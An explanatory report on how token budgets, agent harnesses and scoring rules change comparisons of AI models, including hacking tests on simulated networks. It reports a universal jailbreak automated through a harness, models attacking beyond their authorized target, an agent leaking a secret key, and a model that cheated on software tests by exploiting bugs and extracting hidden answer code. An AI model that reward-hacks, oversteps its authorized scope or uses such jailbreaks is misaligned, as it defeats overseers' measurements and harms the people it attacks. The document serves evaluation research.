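Splitting a fixed budget across several runs gives a model more tries at a task but less time to succeed on each. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run at the full budget with ten runs at a tenth of it. Splitting the budget raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the average rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Two testers could therefore both report results for "10 million tokens per task" but rank models differently, because one allowed a single long run and the other ten short ones.

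The formula also assumes that somebody can recognise a success. This is easy in a hacking test, where the agent either gets the secret file or doesn't. But if an agent produces ten different answers to a research question, a user who can't tell which one is right benefits less than the formula suggests.

### The cost of a success

An attacker with a limited budget may care less about the success rate than about the cost of succeeding. If an attempt costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, it takes an average of 1/p attempts to get one success, so the expected cost per success is

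c/p

Suppose model A succeeds 60% of the time at $30 per attempt, and model B succeeds 20% of the time at $4. On average, A costs $50 per success and B costs $20. B is still cheaper for someone who wants at least a 95% chance of one or more successes, which takes four attempts with A, or $120, and 14 attempts with B, or $56.

A leaderboard of success rates would put A 40 points ahead. That ranking would be correct for an attacker who gets only one chance, perhaps because a failed break-in sets off an alarm, but B is more useful to an attacker who can fail repeatedly without consequences.

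Testers can calculate the same figure by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes, as Irregular proposed. The result depends on the token limit. With a very low limit, hardly any runs succeed, so each success is expensive. As the limit rises, the cost per success falls, then rises again once most of the extra money goes on runs that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests choosing a limit near the point where the cost per success is lowest.

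Choosing the token limit with the lowest cost per success is a sensible way to save money, but it can hide capabilities. Suppose that runs limited to 10 million tokens cost $4 on average and succeed 20% of the time, while runs limited to 50 million cost $10 and succeed 40% of the time. The cost per success is $20 at the lower limit and $25 at the higher one, so an evaluator using this method would choose the lower limit, even though the higher one doubles the success rate. Someone asking whether a model can carry out a dangerous attack at all should use the higher limit, especially since the costs are small. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60.

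### Tokens, dollars and hours

Giving two systems "the same budget" can mean giving them the same number of tokens, the same amount of money or the same time. These are different comparisons if the systems differ in price or speed.

Suppose model A costs $2 per million tokens and uses 2 million tokens an hour. Model B costs $6 per million and uses 6 million an hour. Each would need 30 million tokens to complete the same attack.

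| Shared limit | Tokens for A | Tokens for B | Who can finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million tokens | 30 million | 30 million | Both |
| $60 | 30 million | 10 million | Only A |
| 5 hours | 10 million | 30 million | Only B |

Even token budgets can differ in what they measure, because some limits count only the text a model writes, while McFadyen and colleagues also count the text it reads. The difference is small for a single question, but an agent that rereads its earlier work at every step can use most of its budget on reading.

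A time or cost limit can separate models that otherwise have the same success rate. AISI tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than its earlier ones. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, broke in on every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. With a limit of 24 hours or $200, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would still have succeeded, compared with at most half of GPT-6 Astra's.

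According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. If some of GPT-6 Astra's runs did not finish, they are censored observations, and leaving them out could make the model look better than it is. Excluding unfinished runs would tend to favour slower systems, because slow runs are more likely to remain unfinished.

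The right unit for a budget depends on what the comparison is for. Dollars make sense when the concern is an attacker with limited funds, and hours are better for a defender who wants to know how quickly an attack could unfold. Tokens are useful for studying the models themselves, since prices can change suddenly and speed depends on the hardware.

Testers can also set budgets relative to the cost of paying a person to do the task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising costs. Models are completing larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, and they may be using more computing power relative to the human cost of the same task. If testers allowed 5% of the human cost for every task, for example, longer tasks would get more tokens and would no longer be the first to hit the limit. The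 budget would then depend on the human baseline, which is uncertain.

### "The Last Ones"

Systems are hard to compare when each run is long and expensive, as in The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network. The attack has 32 steps across four sections of the network, which has about 20 machines. An agent starts without passwords and has to steal some, move between machines and reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

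No model AISI tested could complete the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, every model would therefore have had a completion rate of zero, and the test would have shown no difference between them. Splitting 100 million tokens into ten runs of 10 million would also have produced only failures, while a single run of 100 million had a real chance of success.

With 100 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI then tested a newer version of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10. Ten runs each are too few to show that the newer version is more reliable. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10.

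Fisher's exact test, which is designed for such small numbers, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if both versions were equally good. If the nine successes in the 20 runs were divided at random between two groups of ten, the split would be 3 and 6, or more uneven, about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37). The completion counts are therefore very weak evidence that the newer version is better. Against 3 successes in 10, the newer version would need 9 in 10 to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, since 8 in 10 would give p ≈ 0.07.

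OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows the same problem. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported 2 completions in 10 runs, while AISI reported 3 in 10 in May, so a difference of one run changed the completion rate by 10 percentage points.

Failures are just as hard to interpret. AISI ran several older models only five times at 100 million tokens. Five failures in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level.

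Testers would need 40 to 50 runs of each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 per run for The Last Ones, so comparing two systems might cost $6,000 to $8,000, which seems affordable for a government institute. The same number of runs on Zero Energy, a harder test, would cost $24,000 to $30,000 at the median costs of the two Astra models and take more than 2,000 hours of running time.

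Counting the steps an agent completes gives more information about each run, because it distinguishes a run that stopped at step 3 from one that stopped at step 31. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. AISI has other evidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview is stronger. It completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had never completed it.

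Even a curve of steps against tokens can mislead if its average covers different runs at different budgets. AISI ran Claude Opus 4.5 and two other models 15 times up to 10 million tokens, but only five times up to 100 million. A bend in the curve at 10 million tokens could therefore be due to which runs continued.

### Comparing whole curves

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets and comparing models only where their ranges overlap. If one model has results up to 100 million tokens and another up to 10 million, they can be compared only up to 10 million.

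If model A's curve is above model B's at every shared budget, A dominates B over that range, and the conclusion that A did better doesn't depend on which of those budgets the tester chose. If the curves cross, neither model dominates, and the report should give the budget at which the lead changes. The lead still has to be larger than the noise. A lead at 20 different budgets doesn't count as 20 separate confirmations, because all the points on a curve come from the same runs and one lucky early success raises every point after it.

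Scores measured at different budgets can still be compared when the system with the smaller budget scores higher. If a task counts as solved once any answer has been right, a system's score can't fall as its budget grows. So if system A scores higher at 2.5 million tokens than system B does at 50 million, A is ahead at every budget in between. If B scores higher, the comparison doesn't show which system is better at equal budgets, since B had 20 times as many tokens.

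This argument fails if only the final answer is scored. McFadyen and colleagues found that models on the medical test sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one, so a larger budget can lower the final answer's score.

To see whether a curve is still rising, they compare the score at the limit with the score at half the limit and convert the difference into points per tenfold increase in tokens:

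(S(L) − S(L/2)) / log₁₀ 2

They treat a score as levelling off when it gains less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that scores 57% at 25 million tokens and 60% at 50 million is gaining about 10 points per tenfold increase, so 60% is a lower bound on what it could score with more tokens. On AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models were still gaining more than 1 point per tenfold increase at 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds too.

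If A has levelled off at 60% while B has reached 55% and is still rising, A is ahead over the tested range, but B may well overtake it with a larger budget. A may not have reached its limit either, because a cap on turns can flatten a curve, as can a harness whose summaries of earlier work omit information the model needs to continue.

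## Different tools and harnesses

On long tasks, the same model can get very different scores in two harnesses, even with the same token budget. For example, a large budget is of little use to an agent if its harness deletes a password the agent found an hour earlier.

### What a harness changes

The tool interface determines what information a model receives about its task and what actions it can take. On web tasks, the harness BrowserUse controls the browser through an automation library, while SeeAct has the model work from screenshots. A model that reads images badly would probably do worse in SeeAct, even if it plans well. The programming interface through which the harness calls the model can also affect scores. Epoch AI cites the developer MiniMax, which reported a 23-point difference on the customer-service test tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one.

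A harness also adds its own instructions, which can conflict with the test's. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a web test that required agents to return a blank answer if they couldn't find the information. The harness required them to return an answer anyway and set a separate marker to "false". Some models then gave their reason for abstaining as the answer, which lowered their scores.

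Some harnesses do part of the task for the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a test in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. In the original harness, ordinary software retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the records. On one task, seven models submitted identical, fully correct data. When the models had to do these steps themselves, four still got a perfect score, GPT-4o averaged 0.4 out of 1, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B got zero. Each model had only five runs per harness, and GPT-4o-mini failed because it never submitted anything. Still, the original harness could not have shown any difference between these models on that task, however many runs they had.

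Internet access is another condition that testers have to match. When a model can browse, its score reflects what it can find online as well as what it learned in training. This is realistic if the concern is an attacker with an internet connection. But the web changes, and testers who allow browsing have to block sites that carry the test's answers. Epoch AI notes that they need to keep updating the list. Two tests that both allow internet access may therefore have different conditions if their lists differ or they took place months apart.

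### How compaction changes what a model can finish

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. On a long task, the record of its work eventually outgrows the window. A simple harness then drops the oldest messages, which is called rolling truncation. Compaction instead condenses the model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there.

The difference matters in a test like The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated network. An agent might steal a password near the start and need it many steps later. With rolling truncation, the password eventually drops out of the agent's context, and the agent has to steal it again or find another way in. The agent can still use the password after compaction if the summary includes it.

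OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 performs better on the company's cyber ranges (simulated networks for testing hacking) when the harness uses compaction. A tester whose harness lacked compaction would underestimate the model's abilities, and might conclude that the model can't finish an attack that it could finish with compaction.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how large such effects can be. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out without instructions. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again at each move.

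When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. These figures are for both changes together, so they don't show how much compaction contributed. Matching token budgets is not enough to make two tests comparable, because a model can achieve much more with the same number of tokens in one harness than in another.

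### Whether the safeguards were on

Refusals and filters can lower a score in any harness, so testers have to report them separately. If a model refuses a share r of the tasks and succeeds on a share p of those it attempts, its score is

S = (1 − r) × p

Suppose model A refuses 40% of the tasks in a hacking test and succeeds on 60% of the rest, while model B refuses none and succeeds on 45%. A scores 36% and B scores 45%, but A is probably better at hacking, unless it refused the harder tasks. B's higher score matters to someone using the models as released, but A is more useful to someone who can get around its refusals. OpenAI recommends reporting how many results refusals affected, which would let readers distinguish refusals from failed attempts.

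A comparison can also go wrong if one model has safeguards and the other doesn't. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares how often two models go beyond their authorized target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and GPT-6 Astra never did. The whole gap can be attributed to the models only if Astra also ran without those safeguards.

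Harnesses can also strengthen attacks on safeguards. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got the model to comply with every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. According to OpenAI, the experts then used the coding agent Codex to build a harness that inserted the jailbreak automatically and preserved it over a long session.

### How far a harness moves a score

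On the programming test SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%, presumably in percentage points. It considers the harness the most important choice in setting up such a test.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, found even larger differences when they reconstructed the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard from its public records. Only 61 of the 134 submissions had a single usable model label, so the researchers standardized the model names by hand and inferred the harness from each submission's name. Among models that appeared in at least two harnesses, the median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 15.6 points, while the top thirty submissions were all within 8.8 points of each other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 63.4% across nine harnesses.

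These gaps also reflect differences in the teams' skill and effort, and in when they submitted their agents between 2023 and 2025. Even repeat submissions with the same model and harness names differed by a median of 5.4 points, partly because teams kept changing their harnesses. The comparison with the top thirty also exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the top thirty are all high scores, while a model's worst harness may be an early experiment. Still, a lead of two or three points on this leaderboard could easily come from the harness.

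ARC Prize, the organization behind ARC-AGI-3, has cleaner evidence, because it ran one model in two harnesses itself. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results on the benchmark's semi-private games:

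| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

On the same day, ARC Prize published best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. These runs used different effort settings, so the 37-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. At the same effort setting, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. Effort also appears to matter more in the Standard harness, where scores vary by 45 points across settings, than in the Provider Adapter, where scores are all close to 100% and vary by only about three points. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

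The press then compared results from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. Astra's lead is then 55 points instead of 92, which is still very large. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses and labels them on its leaderboard.

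### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Most published results don't let readers separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Kapoor and colleagues checked nine tests of agents for results on the models they were interested in. Only two of the tests had results for four or more of those models run with the same harness. They built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to fill this gap.

HAL runs agents on hundreds of virtual machines at once and records their costs and everything they do. Any harness can connect to it through a simple interface. For their first results, Kapoor and colleagues did 21,730 runs with nine models on nine tests of coding, web navigation, scientific work and customer service, for about $40,000 in total. They used one or two harnesses per test.

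On Online Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 to run, while Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse cost $1,577. Their accuracy differed by only two points, so a table of accuracy alone would not show the ninefold difference in cost. Because both the model and the harness changed, we can't tell how much of that difference came from each.

On the same test, Claude models did better in BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. Using either as the shared harness would therefore favor one family of models.

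Kapoor and colleagues also compared harnesses built for a particular test with a general-purpose one. The specialized harness was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

Even a specialized harness may be far from the best available. HAL's developers later tested Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench with their own specialized harness. The researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that a harness using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did much better. After checking his results and correcting some grading errors, they announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the model had effectively solved the test.

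### Does the order of the models survive?

A harness that helps some models more than others can change their ranking. Several studies from 2026 provide evidence on how often this happens, and their results appear at first to conflict.

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, reports that rankings stay largely stable when the harness changes, but scores do not. The study covered eight tests and 33 harnesses, and aimed to save money by running agents on fewer tasks. For each harness, Ndzomga set aside the agents that used it, chose a subset of tasks using the other agents' results, and checked how well that subset predicted the full-test results of the agents set aside. With the best selection method for each test, the subset put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. It predicted their scores less well, explaining about 65% of the variance.

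Ndzomga's study shows that a short test can rank agents in an unfamiliar harness much as the full test would. It doesn't show that models keep their rank when the harness changes, because Ndzomga never moved a model from one harness to another. The harness also isn't the only reason for the poorer score predictions, since they were even worse (54%) when Ndzomga set aside agents at random.

Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o on 15 tau-bench tasks in each of the four harnesses that come with the test, and the models' ranking changed with the harness. GPT-4o tied with Sonnet in one harness and came last in another. Changing only the harness moved a single model's average reward by up to 0.267, on a scale from 0 to 1.

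On 15 tasks, a difference of 0.267 is only four tasks. Each model attempted each task once per harness, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the differences were not statistically significant and that chance alone could produce variation of about this size. One of the harnesses may also be flawed. Kapoor and colleagues had dropped a tau-bench harness that shows the model worked examples, because some of those examples came from the test itself, and one of the four that Zhang and colleagues used is of this type. Zhang and colleagues' result shows that reversals can happen in a small test, but not how often the harness, rather than chance, causes them.

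Liu and colleagues found stronger evidence that models gain unequally from harnesses. They made nine comparisons, each between two models that had both been tested in the same two harnesses. In six of them, the advantage of one harness over the other differed significantly between the models. In two cases, the better harness for one model was the worse for the other.

The harness that gives the higher score can differ between models without changing how the models rank. Suppose model A scores 60% in one harness and 50% in another, while model B scores 30% and 40%. A scores higher in the first harness and B scores higher in the second, but A leads B in both.

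### Measuring agreement between harnesses

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, tackled the question with 30,859 runs, most of them from HAL. They divided the variance in results into parts. Let σ²_M be the variance due to lasting differences between models, and σ²_MA the variance due to some models suiting some harnesses better than others. Two further parts depend on the tasks: σ²_IM, from models being better at some tasks than others, and σ²_e, which is everything left over. For a test with n tasks, the *inter-scaffold reliability* is

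(σ²_M + σ²_IM/n) / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n + σ²_MA + σ²_e/n)

This measures how similar the model rankings from two randomly chosen harnesses would be on the same tasks. It is close to 1 if the rankings would be nearly the same, and close to 0 if the ranking from one harness would barely help predict the ranking from the other.

The estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. Both are rough, because each test had only two or three harnesses. The 95% intervals run from almost zero to 0.58 for Online Mind2Web and from 0.63 to 0.95 for CORE-Bench Hard.

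Hardy and colleagues also estimated how reliably a test ranks models in general, as opposed to models in particular harnesses. With n tasks and a harnesses, the reliability is

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n + σ²_MA/a + σ²_e/(n × a))

More tasks shrink only the terms divided by n. However many tasks there are, σ²_MA/a remains, and only more harnesses reduce it.

For example, let σ²_M = 1, σ²_MA = 0.5, σ²_IM = 1 and σ²_e = 3.3. A test with 50 tasks and one harness has a reliability of 0.63. Using 500 tasks raises the reliability only to 0.66, while running the same 50 tasks with four harnesses raises it to 0.86 and needs fewer runs per model (200 instead of 500).

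In the real data, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10. On Online Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. More tasks are worth adding when models' results vary a lot from task to task, but they can't show how a model would do in an untested harness.

### Why the studies disagree

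Much of the disagreement arises because the studies rank different things. Ndzomga ranks complete agents, meaning a model plus its harness. Hardy and colleagues found that agent rankings are very reliable (0.94 to 0.99), while the reliability of rankings of the models themselves ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Both studies draw heavily on HAL, so their results are compatible. The tests rank agents consistently, but an agent's place may depend heavily on its harness.

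How close the models are also matters. If A leads B by d points in one harness, and moving to another raises A's score by g_A and B's by g_B, then B overtakes A when

g_B − g_A > d

In Liu and colleagues' data, switching from the SWE-agent harness to EPAM AI/Run was associated with a gain of 19.0 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 10.2 for Claude Sonnet 4. The two gains differ by 8.8 points, as much as the whole spread of the top thirty. A difference that large would reverse the ranking of many pairs of models with similar scores, but hardly any pairs with very different scores. HAL's models range from the cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5, so a good share of the pairs that Ndzomga's method ranked correctly probably didn't have similar scores.

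With fewer tasks, more of a reversal may be due to chance. With 15 tasks and models that succeed about half the time, two success rates would have to differ by about 36 percentage points to pass the usual 95% threshold in an unpaired comparison. Zhang and colleagues' largest change was under 27 points, so their reversal could be due to chance. A larger test would have shown whether it was real, but adding tasks would not have removed a real reversal.

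The choice of harnesses probably explains much of the rest. SeeAct and BrowserUse present a web page in very different ways. HAL used these two on Online Mind2Web, which has the lowest agreement of any test Hardy and colleagues studied. Rankings from two harnesses with similar tools and memory would presumably agree more. A study that tries only similar harnesses may therefore find stable rankings that a more unusual harness would change.

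### One shared harness or each system's best

The obvious way to make a comparison fair is to give every model the same harness. ARC Prize says that its Standard harness allows an "apples-to-apples comparison across providers", and that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games in it. Epoch AI warns that customizing the harness for each model risks tuning the harness to the test, which would raise the score without making the model more useful elsewhere.

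OpenAI objects that a shared harness can favour some models over others. Its models learned in training to use their earlier reasoning, and its products preserve that reasoning, so a harness that deletes the reasoning tests the models in conditions they were not built for. OpenAI recommends comparing models on evaluations that retain reasoning and use compaction.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in that recommendation, but Astra's results support the factual part of its argument. They don't show that the Standard harness is unfair to OpenAI in particular, since other models might gain as much from their developers' preferred settings. ARC Prize's reply is essentially that the Standard harness measures how models compare under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it.

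Each system's best harness is more relevant for judging danger, since attackers would use it. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure". But the result then depends partly on who did the engineering. If testers spend three months on a harness for model A and three days on one for model B, any lead A has may come from the extra work. OpenAI also says that building a special harness for every task and system is currently impractical.

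Engineering is part of the threat because attackers do it too. This is a good reason to include it in an evaluation, but not to give one system more of it than another. Testers could allow the same number of engineering hours for each model and tune the harnesses on practice tasks that don't count towards the score. This would still favour models that testers already know how to use.

The developer's own harness is not always the best one either. METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that neither product appeared to outperform METR's default harnesses in measurements of the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. One of these defaults, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and repeats. Yet Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench with Claude Code than with HAL's specialized harness. Testers therefore can't assume that a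 developer's product will get better results from a model than a simple harness would.

### A fixed set of harnesses

OpenAI's option of using a small set of standard harnesses is a compromise between the two approaches. Testers should choose the set in advance, because someone who tries twenty harnesses and reports three can easily pick the three that favour one model, even without meaning to.

The set should contain harnesses that differ in ways likely to matter, such as one simple neutral harness and one from each developer whose models are in the test. Every model then runs in every harness, including its competitors'. Suppose two models get these scores:

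| Harness | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple neutral harness | 56% | 50% |
| A's developer's harness | 52% | 43% |
| B's developer's harness | 60% | 66% |
| Average | 56% | 53% |
| Best | 60% | 66% |

A does better on average and in two of the three harnesses, but B has the highest single score. If the gaps are larger than the noise, someone choosing a model for an existing product should look at the row for the harness most like their own. Someone worried about what an attacker could do should pay more attention to B's 66%, which would be missing from a report that gave only averages.

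The best score in such a table tends to be slightly too high, because a harness that got lucky is more likely to score highest. Testers can correct for this by choosing each model's best harness on one set of tasks and measuring its score on another. With three harnesses, the compromise also needs three times as many runs, unless the tester uses fewer tasks. Hardy and colleagues' results suggest that this is often a good trade. If A leads B in every harness by more than the noise, the ranking is much more credible than one from a single harness, though a harness outside the set could still reverse it.

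## Different scoring rules

Two testers can run the same model on the same tasks, with the same harness and budget, and still publish very different scores, because each has to decide what counts as a success. They choose whether an unfinished task earns partial credit, whether one success in several attempts is enough, and whether software, a person or another AI model grades the results. They also need rules for runs that crashed and runs in which the model refused or cheated.

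OpenAI reports both single-attempt and four-attempt results for SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Astra leads by about 32 points with one attempt each and by about 31 with four. Comparing Astra's single-attempt score with Sol's four-attempt score would give a lead of about 19 points, and the opposite mistake would give about 43.

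When a model refuses a task, testers can count the refusal as a failure, leave the task out, or pass it to another model. The model in the earlier example, which refuses 40% of the tasks and solves 60% of the rest, scores 36% if refusals count as failures and 60% if refused tasks are left out. If a second model takes over the refused tasks and solves 45% of them, the two models together score 54%. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it used this kind of fallback on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, where Claude Opus 5 replaced Claude Fable 5.1 when it refused.

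The rule for scoring crashes usually matters less than other scoring rules. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that explore unfamiliar software, counts one of 82 desktop tasks as zero because the task's set-up failed, whereas METR restarts runs when its infrastructure breaks. With 82 equally weighted tasks, restarting one failed task instead of counting it as zero can change the score by at most 1.2 percentage points.

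### Partial credit

Many tests give a task either full marks or none. Others award credit for each part the agent gets right. If sᵢ is the share of the credit an agent earns on task i, and there are N equally weighted tasks, the two scores are

partial score = (s₁ + s₂ + ... + s_N) / N

full completion = (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

Two models can change places depending on which of these a tester reports:

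| Task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 20% | 70% |
| 4 | 0% | 60% |
| 5 | 0% | 40% |
| **Partial score** | 44% | 70% |
| **Full completion** | 40% | 20% |

Model A is more useful to someone who needs finished work, while Model B is more useful to someone willing to finish the work themselves. In a hacking test, Model B could be more worrying if a human attacker can supply the missing steps.

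*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reports both scores for a test of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts and bank records. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, and software checks the computer's final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. The best model in the paper, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. OpenAI later reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

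Astra's figure includes partial credit. Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% with partial credit, so the gap shrinks from 52 points to about 18 when both models are scored that way. That comparison is still inexact because OpenAI used a later release of the test and only the 82 tasks that work offline. On OpenAI's version, the newer Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%, 2.4 points behind Astra. OpenAI also notes that its figures for Claude follow the official settings, whereas Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 used modified tasks and grading. Two OSWorld 2.0 scores for the same Claude model could therefore differ.

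Nobody can work out Astra's full completion rate from its partial score alone. If P is the partial score, F the rate of full completion and m the average credit on unfinished tasks, then

F = (P − m) / (1 − m)

Opus 4.8 earned about 43% on the tasks it didn't finish (m). If Astra earned the same on its unfinished tasks, it completed about 52% of all tasks. If it earned 65% on them, it completed only about 22% of all tasks, barely more than Opus 4.8 did.

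The order of two models also changed with the scoring rule in the paper's own results. Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, but GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on partial credit, 49.5% against 48.9%. Neither gap is large for 108 tasks, so both could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that Opus 4.7 may be better at finishing tasks and that the two models are about equal on partial credit.

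Full completion is easy to interpret, but it doesn't distinguish models when the tasks are too hard. In XLANG Lab's plot, no model completed any task of more than 163 minutes. Partial credit can still separate models on such tasks, but the result depends on which checkpoints the testers chose and how they weighted them.

Neither score necessarily reflects harm done during the task. In one of XLANG Lab's examples, an agent uploads a project as instructed but leaks a secret key. *OSWorld 2.0* covers such side effects in separate safety reports. A tester who counted the leak as a failure would get a lower score from the same run.

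### When a model cheats

Cheating caused a much bigger scoring problem when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested in its ReAct harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

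METR calculated Sol's 50% time horizon from the same set of runs under three rules:

| Runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Right if, without the shortcut, Sol would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | failed |
| Left out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | done as well as in its other runs on similar tasks |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given | succeeded |

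The last column follows from some simple algebra. Suppose a model makes n runs on tasks of similar length, succeeds honestly in s of them and cheats in c. Let q be the chance that it would have succeeded honestly in the runs where it cheated. Its honest success rate is then

(s + q × c) / n

Suppose a model succeeds honestly in s of n runs and cheats in c others, and q is the success rate assigned to the runs with cheating. Counting cheating as failure sets q to 0, and counting it as success sets q to 1. Leaving those runs out gives a score of s/(n − c), which is the same as setting q to the model's success rate in its other runs. With two honest successes, three honest failures and five runs with cheating, the three rules give scores of 20%, 70% and 40%.

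The right value of q depends on why the model cheats. If it cheats only when it is stuck, q is close to zero, and leaving out those runs overstates its ability. But a model may also cheat on a task it could have done properly, in which case METR's standard rule of counting cheating as failure understates its ability. That makes the rule risky for ruling out a dangerous capability, though it is reasonable for deciding whether a score deserves credit.

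The horizons differ so much partly because METR measures them on a logarithmic scale. Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings. At METR's usual slope of 0.6 per doubling, that means the success rate on tasks of a given length rises from roughly 20% to 80%. A high rate of cheating on the longest tasks could produce a change that large.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Even the lowest holds only if METR found the cheating and q is close to zero. Excluding the runs with cheating left no data for several informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The two higher estimates are also far above 16 hours, the point at which METR considers its suite unreliable. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model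 before it*.

METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, Sol's developer. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on OpenAI's own tests.

Sol's rank also depends on the scoring rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours, Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead. Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of at least 16 hours, so it ranks ahead of Sol if cheating counts as failure. Under the other two rules, we can't tell which ranks higher, because 16 hours is only a lower bound.

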